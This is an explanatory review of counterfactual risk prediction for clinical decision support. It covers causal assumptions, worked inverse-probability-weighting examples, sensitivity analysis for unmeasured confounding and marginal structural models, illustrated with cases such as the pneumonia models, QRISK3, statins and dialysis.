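# Counterfactual risk prediction for clinical decision support: methods and evaluation

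## What a risk score means when past patients were treated

A clinical risk score is a formula that calculates a patient's probability of having a given event within a given time from facts such as age, blood pressure and smoking. Statisticians fit the formula to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. Doctors use it to tell new patients what to expect and, very often, to choose treatments. In England, for instance, guidelines recommend a statin (a drug that lowers cholesterol) for people whose ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke reaches 10%.

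Many of the patients in those records received treatment, sometimes the same treatment that the doctor is now considering, and their outcomes reflect it. Counterfactual risk prediction methods address this by estimating a patient's risk under a specified treatment choice, such as her chance of a heart attack if she takes a statin for the next ten years, or if she takes none. This approach, also called prediction under interventions, combines ordinary prediction modelling with causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with the effects of actions.

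### Basic terms

A standard risk score estimates risk under current care, meaning whatever treatment patients received in the development data, the records used to fit the score. For example, a result of 8% from QRISK3, a British score for cardiovascular disease, means that about 8 in 100 similar people developed heart disease or had a stroke within ten years, some of them while taking drugs to prevent it.

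A potential outcome is the outcome a patient would have under a given treatment, written Y^a for treatment a. If a man would have a heart attack within ten years without a statin but not with one, his Y^0 is 1 and his Y^1 is 0. Nobody can observe both, since he either takes the drug or doesn't. The untreated risk is the risk if doctors withheld the treatment for the whole prediction period. If 12 in 100 men like him would have a heart attack within ten years without statins, their untreated risk is 12%. Predicted benefit is the difference between a patient's predicted risks with and without treatment. If those risks are 9% with the statin and 12% without it, the predicted benefit is 3 percentage points.

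Van Geloven (2024) expressed the contrast in notation in *Prediction under interventions*, a seminar for biostatisticians. A standard score estimates E(Y | X), the average outcome among people with characteristics X. A counterfactual model estimates E(Y^a | X), the average outcome if everyone with characteristics X received treatment a. Developers need different data and assumptions to estimate the two quantities.

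Researchers judge predictions mostly by calibration, discrimination and the Brier score. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the frequency of events. Among 1,000 people whom a well-calibrated score puts at 10%, about 100 have the event. Discrimination is how well the predictions rank people who have the event above people who do not. It is usually measured by the AUC or, for outcomes followed over time, the c-index. For both measures, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017) reported 0.88 for QRISK3 in women in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, so lower is better. A prediction of 20% contributes (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the patient has the event and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if not.

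Developers normally compute all of these measures by comparing predictions with what happened under the care patients actually received. A score can therefore do well on every measure and still mislead a doctor considering changing that care.

### Asthma and the pneumonia models

The best-known case comes from an American project of the 1990s that aimed to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis et al., 1997) compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died. The models performed well by the usual standards. Among the 30% or so of patients that each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

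One of the methods under test produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the care was so effective that they died less often than other patients. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) more cautiously calls this the likely explanation.

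The arithmetic behind the rule is simple. For any kind of patient,

risk under current care = (share treated × risk among the treated) + (share untreated × risk among the untreated).

If "treated" here means given intensive care, a large share of asthmatic patients were treated, so their predicted risk was close to the risk of people in intensive care. The database included only inpatients, so it had no data on asthmatic patients at home. A hospital that sent an asthmatic patient home because of the low score would have withheld the treatment that made the score low.

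Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. They would have preferred data from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but such a trial would be unethical because some severely ill people would be assigned to home.

The team next corrected the asthma pattern by hand. On one dataset, neural networks had predicted much better than logistic regression (an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77), but the team judged them too risky for real patients because nobody could see what other patterns of this kind they contained. Logistic regression also contained the asthma pattern, but a researcher could find the weight on asthma and set it to zero or make it positive. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer, readable type of model to the 14,199 patients, the asthma effect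 appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

Editing a weight removes an absurd recommendation, but it does not estimate the risk an asthmatic patient would face at home. It also depends on someone noticing the problem, and a reviewer who would easily notice a protective effect of asthma would have trouble noticing a slightly flattened effect of age.

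In a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the original model a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the care they will actually receive. Only the treatment decision needs a different quantity.

### Entering treatment as a predictor

One possible remedy is to include treatment as an input to the model and predict risk with it set to "yes" and then to "no". Van Geloven and colleagues tried this with PREDICT, a score for the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease derived from the primary care records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. One of its inputs is whether the patient takes medication to lower blood pressure. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and a ratio of total to HDL cholesterol of 3.5, the predicted risk was 15% with medication and 11%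 without it.

This does not mean she should stop her tablets. The 11% is the average risk for women whose blood pressure is 120 without medication. Many women who need medication to reach 120 have a past diagnosis of hypertension, which raises their cardiovascular risk and led to the prescription but is not among the model's inputs. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. In the notation above, the calculator returns E(Y | X, A = 0), the average outcome among people who were untreated, while the woman wants to know E(Y^0 | X), her risk if she went without treatment.

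This example probably has another problem, because the drug works by lowering blood pressure, which is itself an input. Switching the medication box to "no" while leaving the pressure at 120 describes a woman whose blood pressure stays the same after she stops her tablets, when in fact it would rise. Variables on the path from treatment to outcome are called mediators, and a model that includes them hides part of the treatment's effect. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of a study of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom, in which smokers appeared to have a lower risk of death from COVID-19 than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes. The researchers had warned against a causal reading, but policymakers took the result as a sign that smoking was protective, and France nearly left smokers out of its shielding measures.

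The choice of patients can produce the same kind of error. In several datasets of heart patients only, obese patients had lower mortality than the others. Obesity is a common cause of heart trouble, so heart patients who are not obese are more likely to have some other cause, perhaps a genetic one, which may be deadlier. Obesity can therefore be a sign that a heart patient does not have a deadlier condition, even though gaining weight would not protect anyone from that condition.

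*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same article, lists the conditions under which the yes/no reading would be valid. The other inputs must account for all the confounding, none of them may be a consequence of the treatment, and the selection of patients must not have created a spurious link. Developers seldom consider these conditions when choosing inputs. They pick the inputs that predict best, which can include consequences of the treatment.

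### Keeping only one treatment group

Some developers instead fit the model only to treated patients, or only to untreated patients, hoping to estimate the untreated risk. For the woman in the PREDICT example, a model fitted only to people without blood pressure medication would again estimate her risk at around 11%, because it would be based on the same relatively healthy people.

Models built on treated patients are common where the treatment is drastic. EuroSCORE predicts death after heart surgery, and its developers fitted it only to people who had surgery. Van Geloven and colleagues cite the suggestion that it could help in deciding whether to operate. But surgeons had already turned some patients away, partly for reasons that no database records, such as how frail someone looks, so a patient they would have refused may do worse than the score indicates. The score also contains no information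 about risk without surgery, because everyone in the data had the operation.

The same gap appears throughout the literature on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine takes over the work of the heart and lungs. A systematic review found 58 studies that developed models to predict ECMO outcomes. All 58 used only patients who were already on the machine, yet the stated primary aim of 11 was to inform decisions about whether to start it.

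Restricting the data further, to people who also stay untreated throughout follow-up, introduces another error. Someone who has a heart attack in the first month has had little time to start a drug and so remains in the "never treated" group, whereas someone who stays well for five years has had much longer to start one and be excluded. Early events are therefore overrepresented in the group, and its risk looks too high. This is a form of immortal time bias, which arises because the developer selected patients using treatment decisions made after follow-up began.

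Restricting the data to untreated patients does work in one situation, when the cohort predates the treatment and so no doctor chose who went without it. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) note in *Prediction meets causal inference* that such cohorts are rare and may differ from today's patients in other important ways.

### Leaving treatment out

The remaining option is to ignore treatment altogether, as in QRISK3. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues developed this score on 7.89 million patients in England aged 25 to 84, none of whom had cardiovascular disease or a statin prescription on entering the study. The researchers kept following patients who later started a statin, and ended follow-up only at a diagnosis of cardiovascular disease, death, leaving the practice or the end of the data.

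Treatment drop-in occurs when patients start the treatment after the prediction, during follow-up. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, point out that using a score to guide treatment implicitly assumes that the score gives the risk without treatment. If the treatment works, the score understates that risk. Suppose that a group of patients has an untreated ten-year risk of 11%, that half of them start a statin soon after the prediction, and that the statin cuts risk by a quarter. A standard score would put the group's risk at 0.5 × 11% + 0.5 × 8.25%, or about 9.6%, which is below the 10% threshold for a statin even though the group's untreated risk is above it.

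Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, measured how much predicted risk changes when models account for statins started during follow-up. They used the English primary care records of 1.68 million people, about 14% of whom started statins in that period. One set of models ignored statins, and another assumed, from trial results, that starting them reduced a person's risk by 25%. Accounting for statins raised the mean predicted risk at age 65 from 17.3% to 18.5% for men and from 9.9% to 10.4% for women. Few people crossed the 10% treatment threshold as a result, partly because the threshold is so low that every man over 69 exceeded it in both sets of models. For statins in England, then, ignoring treatment underestimates risk, as critics say, but only slightly. This finding assumes that statins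 reduce everyone's risk by the same proportion.

The difference can be large in other settings. Van Geloven and colleagues (2020) followed 2,045 Dutch patients who had started dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, the predicted risk of dying within ten years was about 43% with transplants as available in those years. Without transplants, it was 59% to 62%, depending on the method of analysis. The same patient had a predicted 34% chance of dying before any transplant and a 5% chance of being alive after ten years without having had one. Each of these figures is a correct answer to a different question about prognosis. The models were illustrative and used only age and type of dialysis, but one should expect a gap like this one, of 16 points or more, when many patients get a treatment that works well.

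A high score under current care is also hard to use. The model doesn't estimate what more aggressive treatment would achieve, even though a high score seems to call for it, and "current care" is rarely defined well enough to say what would count as more aggressive. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) states that every such prediction assumes doctors will go on making the same treatment decisions as before. Using the score to change those decisions breaks that assumption, a problem that several authors call the prediction paradox.

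### When one risk is enough

Ideally, a patient deciding about treatment would know both her risk with it and her risk without it, but sometimes one is enough. If her untreated risk is 2%, no treatment can lower it by more than 2 percentage points, so she and her doctor may decide against treatment without knowing exactly how well the drug works. Treatment thresholds for statins are based on this reasoning, which is why a score like QRISK3 should estimate untreated risk. The treated risk can also be enough, since a poor outlook even with a major operation may alone be a reason not to operate.

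A high untreated risk is less conclusive, because it means that a patient could benefit from treatment, not that they will. If two patients both have an untreated risk of 30%, treatment might lower one's risk to 15% and the other's only to 29%. They should probably choose differently if the treatment has serious side effects, so the decision should be based on the risk both with and without treatment. One shortcut is to apply a relative risk reduction from trials to everybody, as Xu and colleagues did with their 25%, but this is only as good as the assumption that the reduction is the same for all patients.

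The predicted benefit is also not enough by itself. A reduction of 3 percentage points could mean going from 5% to 2% or from 60% to 57%, and patients may well feel differently about the two. Van Geloven and colleagues therefore prefer to report the two risks separately, which still lets readers calculate the difference.

### From prognosis to prediction under interventions

Doctors and statisticians noticed this problem long before counterfactual risk prediction had a name. Hilden and Habbema (1987), in *Prognosis in medicine*, divided prognosis into patient data, medical intervention, outcome, probabilities and utilities (how much each outcome matters to the patient), and concluded that it "cannot be divorced from contemplated medical action". Ten years later, Cooper and colleagues ended their pneumonia paper with a plan to predict outcomes separately for treatment at home and in hospital,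 using data that another study had already collected on both inpatients and outpatients. The plan amounted to counterfactual risk prediction, although separate predictions alone would not have adjusted for the reasons doctors had sent some patients home.

Most of the current terminology dates from the last few years. In 2020 van Geloven and colleagues adapted a framework from drug regulators, who had begun to require a precise statement of what a trial estimates when patients change treatment midway. For risk models, the equivalent is the prediction estimand, the exact quantity a model should predict. It specifies the population, the time of use, the outcome, the horizon, the predictors and the treatment condition. For a statin score, it might be the risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years if the patient takes no statin during that time, given age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol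 and smoking, among adults at a routine doctor's visit who have no cardiovascular disease and are not on a statin. Standard scores leave out the treatment condition. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (Lin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2021) surveyed methods for estimating such quantities, and "counterfactual prediction" and "prediction under interventions" have since become interchangeable names for the task. Estimating these risks from records of routine care always requires assumptions about why patients got the treatment they did.

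A 2025 article on psychiatry suggested that prediction models without a causal basis may be futile or even harmful. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, called that conclusion overstated and misleading. They argue that a clinical prediction model is meant to estimate the probability of an outcome from a patient's characteristics, whether or not those characteristics cause it. This is a fair defence of scores used to plan hospital beds or tell patients what to expect, but a weaker one of scores used to guide treatment, which is how developers tend to present them. In a review of COVID-19 prediction models that van Geloven cites, 64% of the papers recommended their model for treatment decisions.

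## Assumptions needed to estimate risk under a chosen treatment

Developers of counterfactual models assume consistency, exchangeability and positivity to estimate risk under a treatment choice that some patients did not receive. When all three assumptions hold, developers can use either of two formulas to estimate this risk from ordinary records.

### An example with 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients of the same age and sex, 500 severely ill and 500 mildly ill. Its doctors treat 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the mildly ill ones. Without treatment, 40% of the severely ill and 10% of the mildly ill would die, and treatment halves both risks. A developer wants a score based only on age and sex, so all 1,000 patients will get the same score. If nobody received the treatment, 200 severely ill and 50 mildly ill patients would die, an untreated risk of 25%. If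 everybody received it, half as many would die, a risk of 12.5%.

The raw records give quite different figures. Of the 500 untreated patients, 100 are severe cases and 400 are mild, and 40 of each die, which is 16% overall. Of the 500 treated patients, 400 are severe cases and 100 are mild, and 80 of the severe cases and 5 of the mild ones die, which is 17% overall. Anyone comparing the treated and untreated patients would think that the treatment slightly raises the risk of death, when it halves that risk.

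If the hospital recorded severity, the developer can correct this by calculating the risk separately for severe and mild patients and then averaging over the mix among all 1,000 patients: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%. Inverse probability weighting gives the same estimate by weighting each patient by one over the probability of the treatment they received. A severe patient had a 20% chance of going untreated, so each untreated severe patient counts as 1/0.2 = 5 people, representing herself and four severe patients who got the treatment. An untreated mild patient counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25.

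| Group | Patients | Deaths | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 40 | 5 | 500 | 200 |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 40 | 1.25 | 500 | 50 |
| Severe, treated | 400 | 80 | 1.25 | 500 | 100 |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 5 | 5 | 500 | 25 |

After weighting, both treatment groups have the same mix of patients as the whole hospital. The untreated risk is 250/1,000, or 25%, and the treated risk is 125/1,000, or 12.5%.

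### The two formulas

Let A be the treatment a patient received and X all the variables measured at the time of prediction, including the confounders. Let X* be the predictors, the part of X that the finished model will use. In the example, X* is age and sex, and X also includes severity. The target is E[Y^a | X*], the average outcome if everyone with predictors X* received treatment a. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2025) derives both formulas for this target.

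The derivation starts from a fact about averages that needs no assumption. A group's average is the average of its subgroups' averages, weighted by their size, so

E[Y^a | X*] = E( E[Y^a | X] | X* ).

The inner term is the risk among patients who are alike on everything measured, such as severely ill patients of one age and sex. Exchangeability is the assumption that, given the measured variables, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. Severe patients who got the treatment and severe patients who didn't would then have died at the same rate under the same treatment. The developer can therefore replace E[Y^a | X] with E[Y^a | X, A = a], the average among those who actually received a. Consistency is the assumption that a patient who received treatment a shows the potential outcome under a, so in that group the recorded outcome Y can stand in for Y^a. This gives

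E[Y^a | X*] = E( E[Y | X, A = a] | X* ),

which is the simplest case of the g-formula. In practice, the developer fits an outcome model to the patients who received a, uses it to predict for everyone, and averages the predictions over the confounders that are not predictors.

Positivity is the assumption that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving treatment a. If it fails, some subgroups contain nobody who received a, so E[Y | X, A = a] is undefined for those subgroups and cannot be included in the average.

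The weighting formula is

E[Y^a | X*] = E( I(A = a) × Y / Pr(A = a | X) | X* ),

where I(A = a) is 1 for patients who received a and 0 for everyone else. Among patients with the same X, the average of I(A = a) × Y is the share who received a multiplied by their average outcome. Dividing by that share leaves E[Y | X, A = a], the inner term of the g-formula. Positivity matters here too, because without it the developer would be dividing by zero. The formulas are mathematically equivalent, but estimates based on them can differ, since one requires a model of the outcome and the other a model of doctors' decisions, and either model may be wrong.

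A model fitted only to untreated patients estimates E[Y | X*, A = 0] instead, which in the example is the 16%.

### Confounders that the finished model does not use

Developers often have data on confounders that the model will not use when it makes predictions. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) gives the example of a child abuse hotline, where call workers decide which reports to investigate partly from what the caller tells them. Calls are recorded, but existing software cannot analyse speech quickly enough to include it in a risk score during the decision. In other settings, a confounder such as race may not be allowed as an input, or users may want a short score that they can understand.

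The usual response is to drop such variables from the training data as well, which brings the confounding back. Coston and colleagues give a formula for the resulting error. Each level of the missing confounder contributes its risk multiplied by the difference between that level's share among patients who received the treatment condition and its share among all patients, and the error is the sum of these contributions. For untreated patients in the hospital example, this is 40% × (0.2 − 0.5) + 10% × (0.8 − 0.5) = −9 percentage points, which matches the gap between 25% and 16%. Estimating severity from age and sex when the model is in use would not help, because the estimate would add no information to them.

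The user does not need severity because she only wants to know the untreated risk for a patient of this age and sex, not to compare treated patients with untreated ones. That risk is 25%, although knowing the severity would give her a more useful answer of 40% or 10%. A researcher who checks the model needs severity because the untreated patients in the validation data are again mostly mild cases. Their death rate is 16%, so a correct prediction of 25% would look badly calibrated.

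### How each assumption can fail

Exchangeability fails when doctors act on something that affects the outcome and is missing from the records, such as how frail a patient looks. No test on the data can rule this out, because it would require outcomes that nobody observed. Van Geloven and colleagues (2020) point out that only the people who made the treatment decisions can confirm what those decisions depended on, which is a good reason to interview them before choosing the confounders.

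Developers can check these assumptions indirectly by comparing the treatment effect estimated from their records with the results of randomised trials, as Boyer and colleagues did for statins in an American cohort. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, note that ordinary prediction models commonly make blood pressure drugs appear to raise cardiovascular risk, when they lower it. Such a result is a clear warning against interpreting a model causally. A plausible effect is weaker evidence in favour of a causal interpretation, since the average effect may be right while the risks for particular kinds of patients are wrong.

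Measuring more variables usually makes exchangeability more plausible, but adjusting for some variables can introduce bias. A collider, for example, is a variable that two others influence, and adjusting for it can create an association between them where none existed. The misleading link between obesity and survival among heart patients arises in much the same way. Developers therefore need medical knowledge to choose X, even if they choose X* purely for prediction.

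Consistency fails when "treatment" covers several different things. A health record may show a statin prescription without showing whether the patient took the tablets, so the risk "on a statin" is an average over people who took them and people who didn't. Consistency also fails when one patient's treatment affects another's outcome, as with vaccination. Van Geloven and colleagues add the subtler case of patients who might take fewer risks if they knew that no treatment was available, so that their untreated risk would differ from the one in the data. Developers can check how many doses or versions of a treatment their records contain, but not whether they have missed a version that matters.

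Sperrin and colleagues need another assumption of this type to predict the effects of diet and exercise, which routine records rarely capture. They assume that two interventions with the same effect on a risk factor have the same effect on the outcome through that factor. Under this assumption, a drug and an exercise programme that each lower blood pressure by 10 mmHg would prevent the same number of heart attacks through that reduction. They say this assumption needs more investigation.

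Positivity is the easiest of the three to check. The developer counts treated and untreated patients of each kind, or estimates each patient's probability of treatment and looks for values near 0 or 1. The pneumonia database completely violated positivity for the decision to treat at home, since it contained only inpatients. Positivity can also fail over time. If every patient with a certain characteristic is on treatment by the end of the first year, van Geloven and colleagues suggest predicting over a shorter period, because the data cannot support a longer one.

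The positivity assumption depends on what the model predicts. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) explains that predicting untreated risk requires only that each person have some chance of going untreated. The assumption therefore holds even if doctors never treat the mildest cases. Predicting benefit requires that each person have some chance of being treated and some chance of going untreated. Positivity is also harder to satisfy for prediction than for estimating an average treatment effect, because both options must occur for every combination of confounders and predictors, and predictors add many combinations. Few datasets include patients of every type, so developers rely on a model to estimate risk for the missing types. Even when positivity holds, very small probabilities can make the estimate depend heavily on a few patients. A patient who had a 1%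 chance of going untreated gets a weight of 100, so her outcome alone can shift the estimate.

### Treatment that continues for years

So far treatment has been a single decision at the time of prediction. A statin score, however, estimates risk with or without ten years of taking the drug, and doctors reconsider the prescription many times during those years. If a woman's cholesterol rises two years after the prediction and her doctor prescribes a statin in response, cholesterol at year two is a time-varying confounder. The developer cannot enter it as a predictor, because nobody knows it at the time of prediction. For women already taking a statin, it is also partly a result of the treatment.

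The assumptions must therefore hold at every visit. Keogh and van Geloven state them for sustained treatment in a paper on evaluating these models. Sequential exchangeability means that, among patients with the same history up to a visit, the treatment decision at that visit is unrelated to how they would fare if they followed the strategy from then on. Sequential positivity means that patients with any such history have some chance of continuing with the strategy. Consistency applies to patients whose whole course of treatment matches the strategy.

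Each patient's weights are multiplied across visits. A patient whose chances of remaining untreated at three successive visits were 90%, 80% and 50% has a weight of 1/(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5), or about 2.8. Over long periods, very few patients may still be following the strategy. If a fifth of untreated patients start treatment each year, only 11% remain untreated after ten years, and each of them counts for more than nine people.

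In the Dutch dialysis study, van Geloven and colleagues estimated mortality without transplants by weighting patients using three measurements taken every six months: a score for other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium. Sequential exchangeability would hold only if these measurements, together with age and type of dialysis, captured everything relevant about who received a kidney. That seems unlikely, since surgeons also judge whether a patient is fit for an operation. The study's different methods gave similar estimates, but all of them would miss the same unrecorded factors, so their agreement provides little evidence about confounding.

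### Never treated, or not treated now

When doctors can reconsider a treatment, "without treatment" has more than one meaning. Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Based Decision Making*, work through these meanings using the example of women with high-risk pregnancies who are going into labour. The decision is whether to perform a caesarean section, and the outcome is death or admission to intensive care, for mother or baby, within 72 hours.

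One possible estimand is the risk if the woman has a vaginal delivery whatever happens. Its meaning does not depend on a hospital's caesarean policy, so it can apply across hospitals with different policies. But it is the risk under a plan that no doctor would commit to.

Another is the risk if she continues with vaginal delivery for the next hour and doctors then decide as usual. This matches the actual choice much better. It also needs exchangeability only for the first decision, because later decisions stay as they were in the data. But the estimate depends on those later decisions, so it will be wrong in a hospital that performs emergency caesareans much more or less readily than in the data.

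A third possibility is to predict risk under an explicit rule, such as performing a caesarean as soon as the baby's heart rate stays below 110 beats per minute for three minutes or exceeds 160. The rule is realistic and does not depend on local habits, but enough women in the data must have received care that happened to follow it.

The choice can considerably change the apparent value of treatment. In the earlier group, a statin reduces ten-year risk from 11% to 8.25%, so starting today lowers risk by 2.75 percentage points compared with never taking one. If half of those who don't start today start soon afterwards, the average risk without starting today is about 9.6%, and starting today lowers risk by only about 1.4 points. A patient unsure about long-term medication needs the comparison with never starting, while a patient wondering whether to wait until the next appointment needs the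 comparison with not starting today.

Van Geloven and colleagues also describe the risk of having the event before treatment starts, which is useful to someone on a transplant waiting list, and the risk of either having the event or needing treatment. Neither can guide the decision to start treatment, because both depend on current treatment habits. Developers often choose among these quantities without acknowledging it. In a review of 16 models of survival on dialysis, developers had ended follow-up at transplantation for five, which implicitly targets the risk if nobody receives a transplant. They did not discuss the assumption this requires for any of the five. For five other models, they did not report how they had handled transplants.

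Repeated use also requires successive predictions for the same patient to agree with each other. Luijken and colleagues imagine recalculating the risk every hour for women still in labour, with updated heart rate, dilatation and blood pressure. Sperrin and colleagues describe how such repeated predictions can become inconsistent. A man with a systolic pressure of 140 starts a blood pressure drug, and at his next visit his pressure is 130. If the model subtracts the drug's full effect and also uses the lower pressure, it counts much of the benefit twice. Their remedy is to keep entering the last value before treatment, 140, which assumes that his pressure would have stayed there without the drug.

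### Sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding

Since developers cannot test exchangeability, the best they can do is calculate how wrong a prediction would be if it failed by a given amount. Suppose that the hospital in the example never recorded severity, so that the analyst knows only that 16% of untreated patients died and that half of all patients were untreated. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, start from an identity that, for untreated risk, reads

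untreated risk = risk among the untreated + share treated × gap.

The gap is the difference between the risk treated patients would have had without treatment and the risk among the untreated. In the example, 80% of treated patients are severe cases, so 34% of them would have died without treatment. The risk among the untreated is 16%, so the gap is 18 percentage points, and 16% + 0.5 × 18 gives the correct 25%.

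The analyst cannot know the gap, so she chooses a plausible range for it. With no assumption, the untreated risk could be anything from 8%, if every treated patient would have survived without treatment, to 58%, if every one would have died. If she assumes that treated patients would have had between 1 and 2.5 times the risk of the untreated, the range narrows to 16% to 28%, which includes the true risk. With an upper limit of 1.5 times, the range is 16% to 20%, which excludes it. The method converts an assumption about hidden confounding into a range of risks, but it does not provide a basis for the assumption. Rambachan and colleagues show that other data can sometimes provide one, such as a related outcome that is available for everyone, or a source of chance variation in decisions, such as the day of the week a patient arrives.

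It can be easier to start from a conclusion and calculate how much hidden confounding would overturn it. In data on loan applications to an Australian bank, a credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes, and Rambachan and colleagues calculated the "breakdown" level of hidden confounding at which that difference would disappear. A hospital could do the same with a treatment threshold. If it treats patients whose untreated risk is 20% or more, a gap of 8 points is enough to reverse the decision suggested by the 16% estimate. The developer can then ask doctors whether the patients they treated might have had a 24% risk without treatment.

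An older approach goes back to work on whether a hidden factor could explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, generalise it to hidden confounders of any kind. Their method uses two numbers: how strongly the confounder is associated with treatment, and how strongly it affects the outcome, both as ratios of risks. Confounding can distort the observed risk ratio by a factor of at most

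(first ratio × second ratio) / (first ratio + second ratio − 1).

In the example, severe illness is four times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones, and it quadruples the risk of death. The factor is 16/7, or 2.29. The observed risk ratio is 17%/16% = 1.06, so the true ratio could be as low as 0.46. It is in fact 0.5. An analyst who suspected a confounder this strong would know not to dismiss the treatment.

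This bound concerns the relative effect of treatment, but a risk model has to predict absolute risks. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a more direct method, based on average potential outcomes. *Exploiting independence constraints for efficient estimation of bounds on causal effects* (2026) takes a related approach that uses a single number, the logarithm of an odds ratio when the outcome is yes/no. For untreated risk in the example, the odds ratio compares treated patients' odds of dying without treatment (34 to 66) with untreated patients' odds (16 to 84), and is about 2.7. Bayesian versions, such as the one in *Stress-Testing Assumptions* (2026), add an imaginary confounder to the model and specify how strongly it affects treatment and outcome.

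### What randomisation secures

If the hospital had assigned treatment by coin toss, each treatment group would have contained about 250 severe and 250 mild patients. In the untreated group, about 100 severe and 25 mild patients would have died, so the raw death rate would have been 25%, and nobody would have needed to record severity. Randomisation ensures exchangeability for assigned treatment, whether or not the model includes the confounders. It also ensures positivity at the start of the trial for the kinds of patients who enrolled.

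Randomisation does not guarantee consistency, because trial staff may monitor patients more closely than an ordinary clinic would, and people may behave differently because they are in a study. If patients in the untreated group later begin taking the drug, or patients in the treated group stop, the trial still gives the risk under assignment to each group. But estimating the risk under ten years of actual treatment, or ten years without it, requires sequential exchangeability, as it does with routine records. Patients who leave the study early for reasons related to their health cause a similar problem.

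Boyer and colleagues therefore think that trials rarely remove the need for the extra assumptions. To do so, a trial would have to recruit from the population in which the model will be used, compare the same treatment strategies, and have perfect adherence and no loss to follow-up. Keogh and van Geloven add that many trials are small and short and have strict entry criteria. Even a large trial may have few patients with a given combination of characteristics in both groups, a difficulty that *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (2021) also raises.

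Randomisation also does not ensure that a result applies to a different mix of patients. A score based on age and sex from a perfect trial in the example hospital would estimate untreated risk at 25%. In a hospital where 80% of patients were severely ill, untreated risk would be 34%, so the score would be too low even though the trial had no confounding.

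## Statistical methods for building the models

A counterfactual risk model needs an estimate of the treatment's effect. Developers can get this estimate from the routine records used to build the rest of the model, from published trial results, or from the individual patient data of one trial. Routine records are plentiful but confounded. Published trial results largely avoid confounding but usually give only one average effect for all patients. Individual patient data let developers look for variation in the effect, though few trials have enough patients to show it clearly.

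### Weighting routine records

When doctors decide on treatment only once, at the time of prediction, weighting is fairly simple. The developer models the probability of treatment given all the confounders, usually with logistic regression. She then keeps the patients who received the treatment condition of interest, gives them inverse probability weights, and fits an ordinary risk model using only the predictors that the finished score will contain. Boyer and colleagues point out that standard software can do this. Starting from an outcome model takes more work, because its predictions depend on confounders that the user may not have. The developer has to fit a second model that predicts the first model's output from the score's predictors alone.

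If treatment can start at any time, the developer can estimate untreated risk by censoring patients when they start it, which means ignoring their follow-up from then on. Suppose that 1,000 people who are not on a statin have a check-up a year after the prediction, and that cholesterol has risen in 200 of them. Without statins, 20% of those 200 and 5% of the other 800 would have a heart attack in the next nine years, which is 80 people, or 8% overall. Doctors prescribe a statin to 60% of the people with raised cholesterol and 10% of the rest. Censoring everyone who starts a statin leaves 80 people with raised cholesterol, of whom 16 have a heart attack, and 720 others, of whom 36 do. The risk appears to be 52/800, or 6.5%, instead of 8%, because censoring removed mostly high-risk people.

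Reweighting corrects this. Each remaining person with raised cholesterol had a 40% chance of staying untreated, so they count as 1/0.4 = 2.5 people. Each of the others had a 90% chance and counts as 1/0.9 = 1.11. The weighted group again contains 200 and 800 people, with 40 heart attacks in each part, and the estimate returns to 8%. A 2021 review by Lin and colleagues describes a version in which Pajouheshnia and colleagues estimated the probability of starting treatment in each period and then fitted a weighted Cox model, the usual regression for the time until an event.

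Censoring discards everything that happens after treatment starts, so the resulting model can only predict untreated risk. A marginal structural model keeps those years and estimates the effect of treatment from them. Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*, proposed this approach for clinical risk scores. In its simplest form, the model is

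logit P(Y = 1 | X₀, A₀, …, A_K) = β₀ + β_X X₀ + β₀ᴬ A₀ + … + β_Kᴬ A_K,

where logit means the logarithm of the odds, X₀ stands for the predictors at the start, and A_k is 1 if the patient is on treatment in year k. Setting every A_k to 0 gives the untreated risk, and setting every one to 1 gives the risk under continuous treatment. The user can also ask about a plan such as starting in year five.

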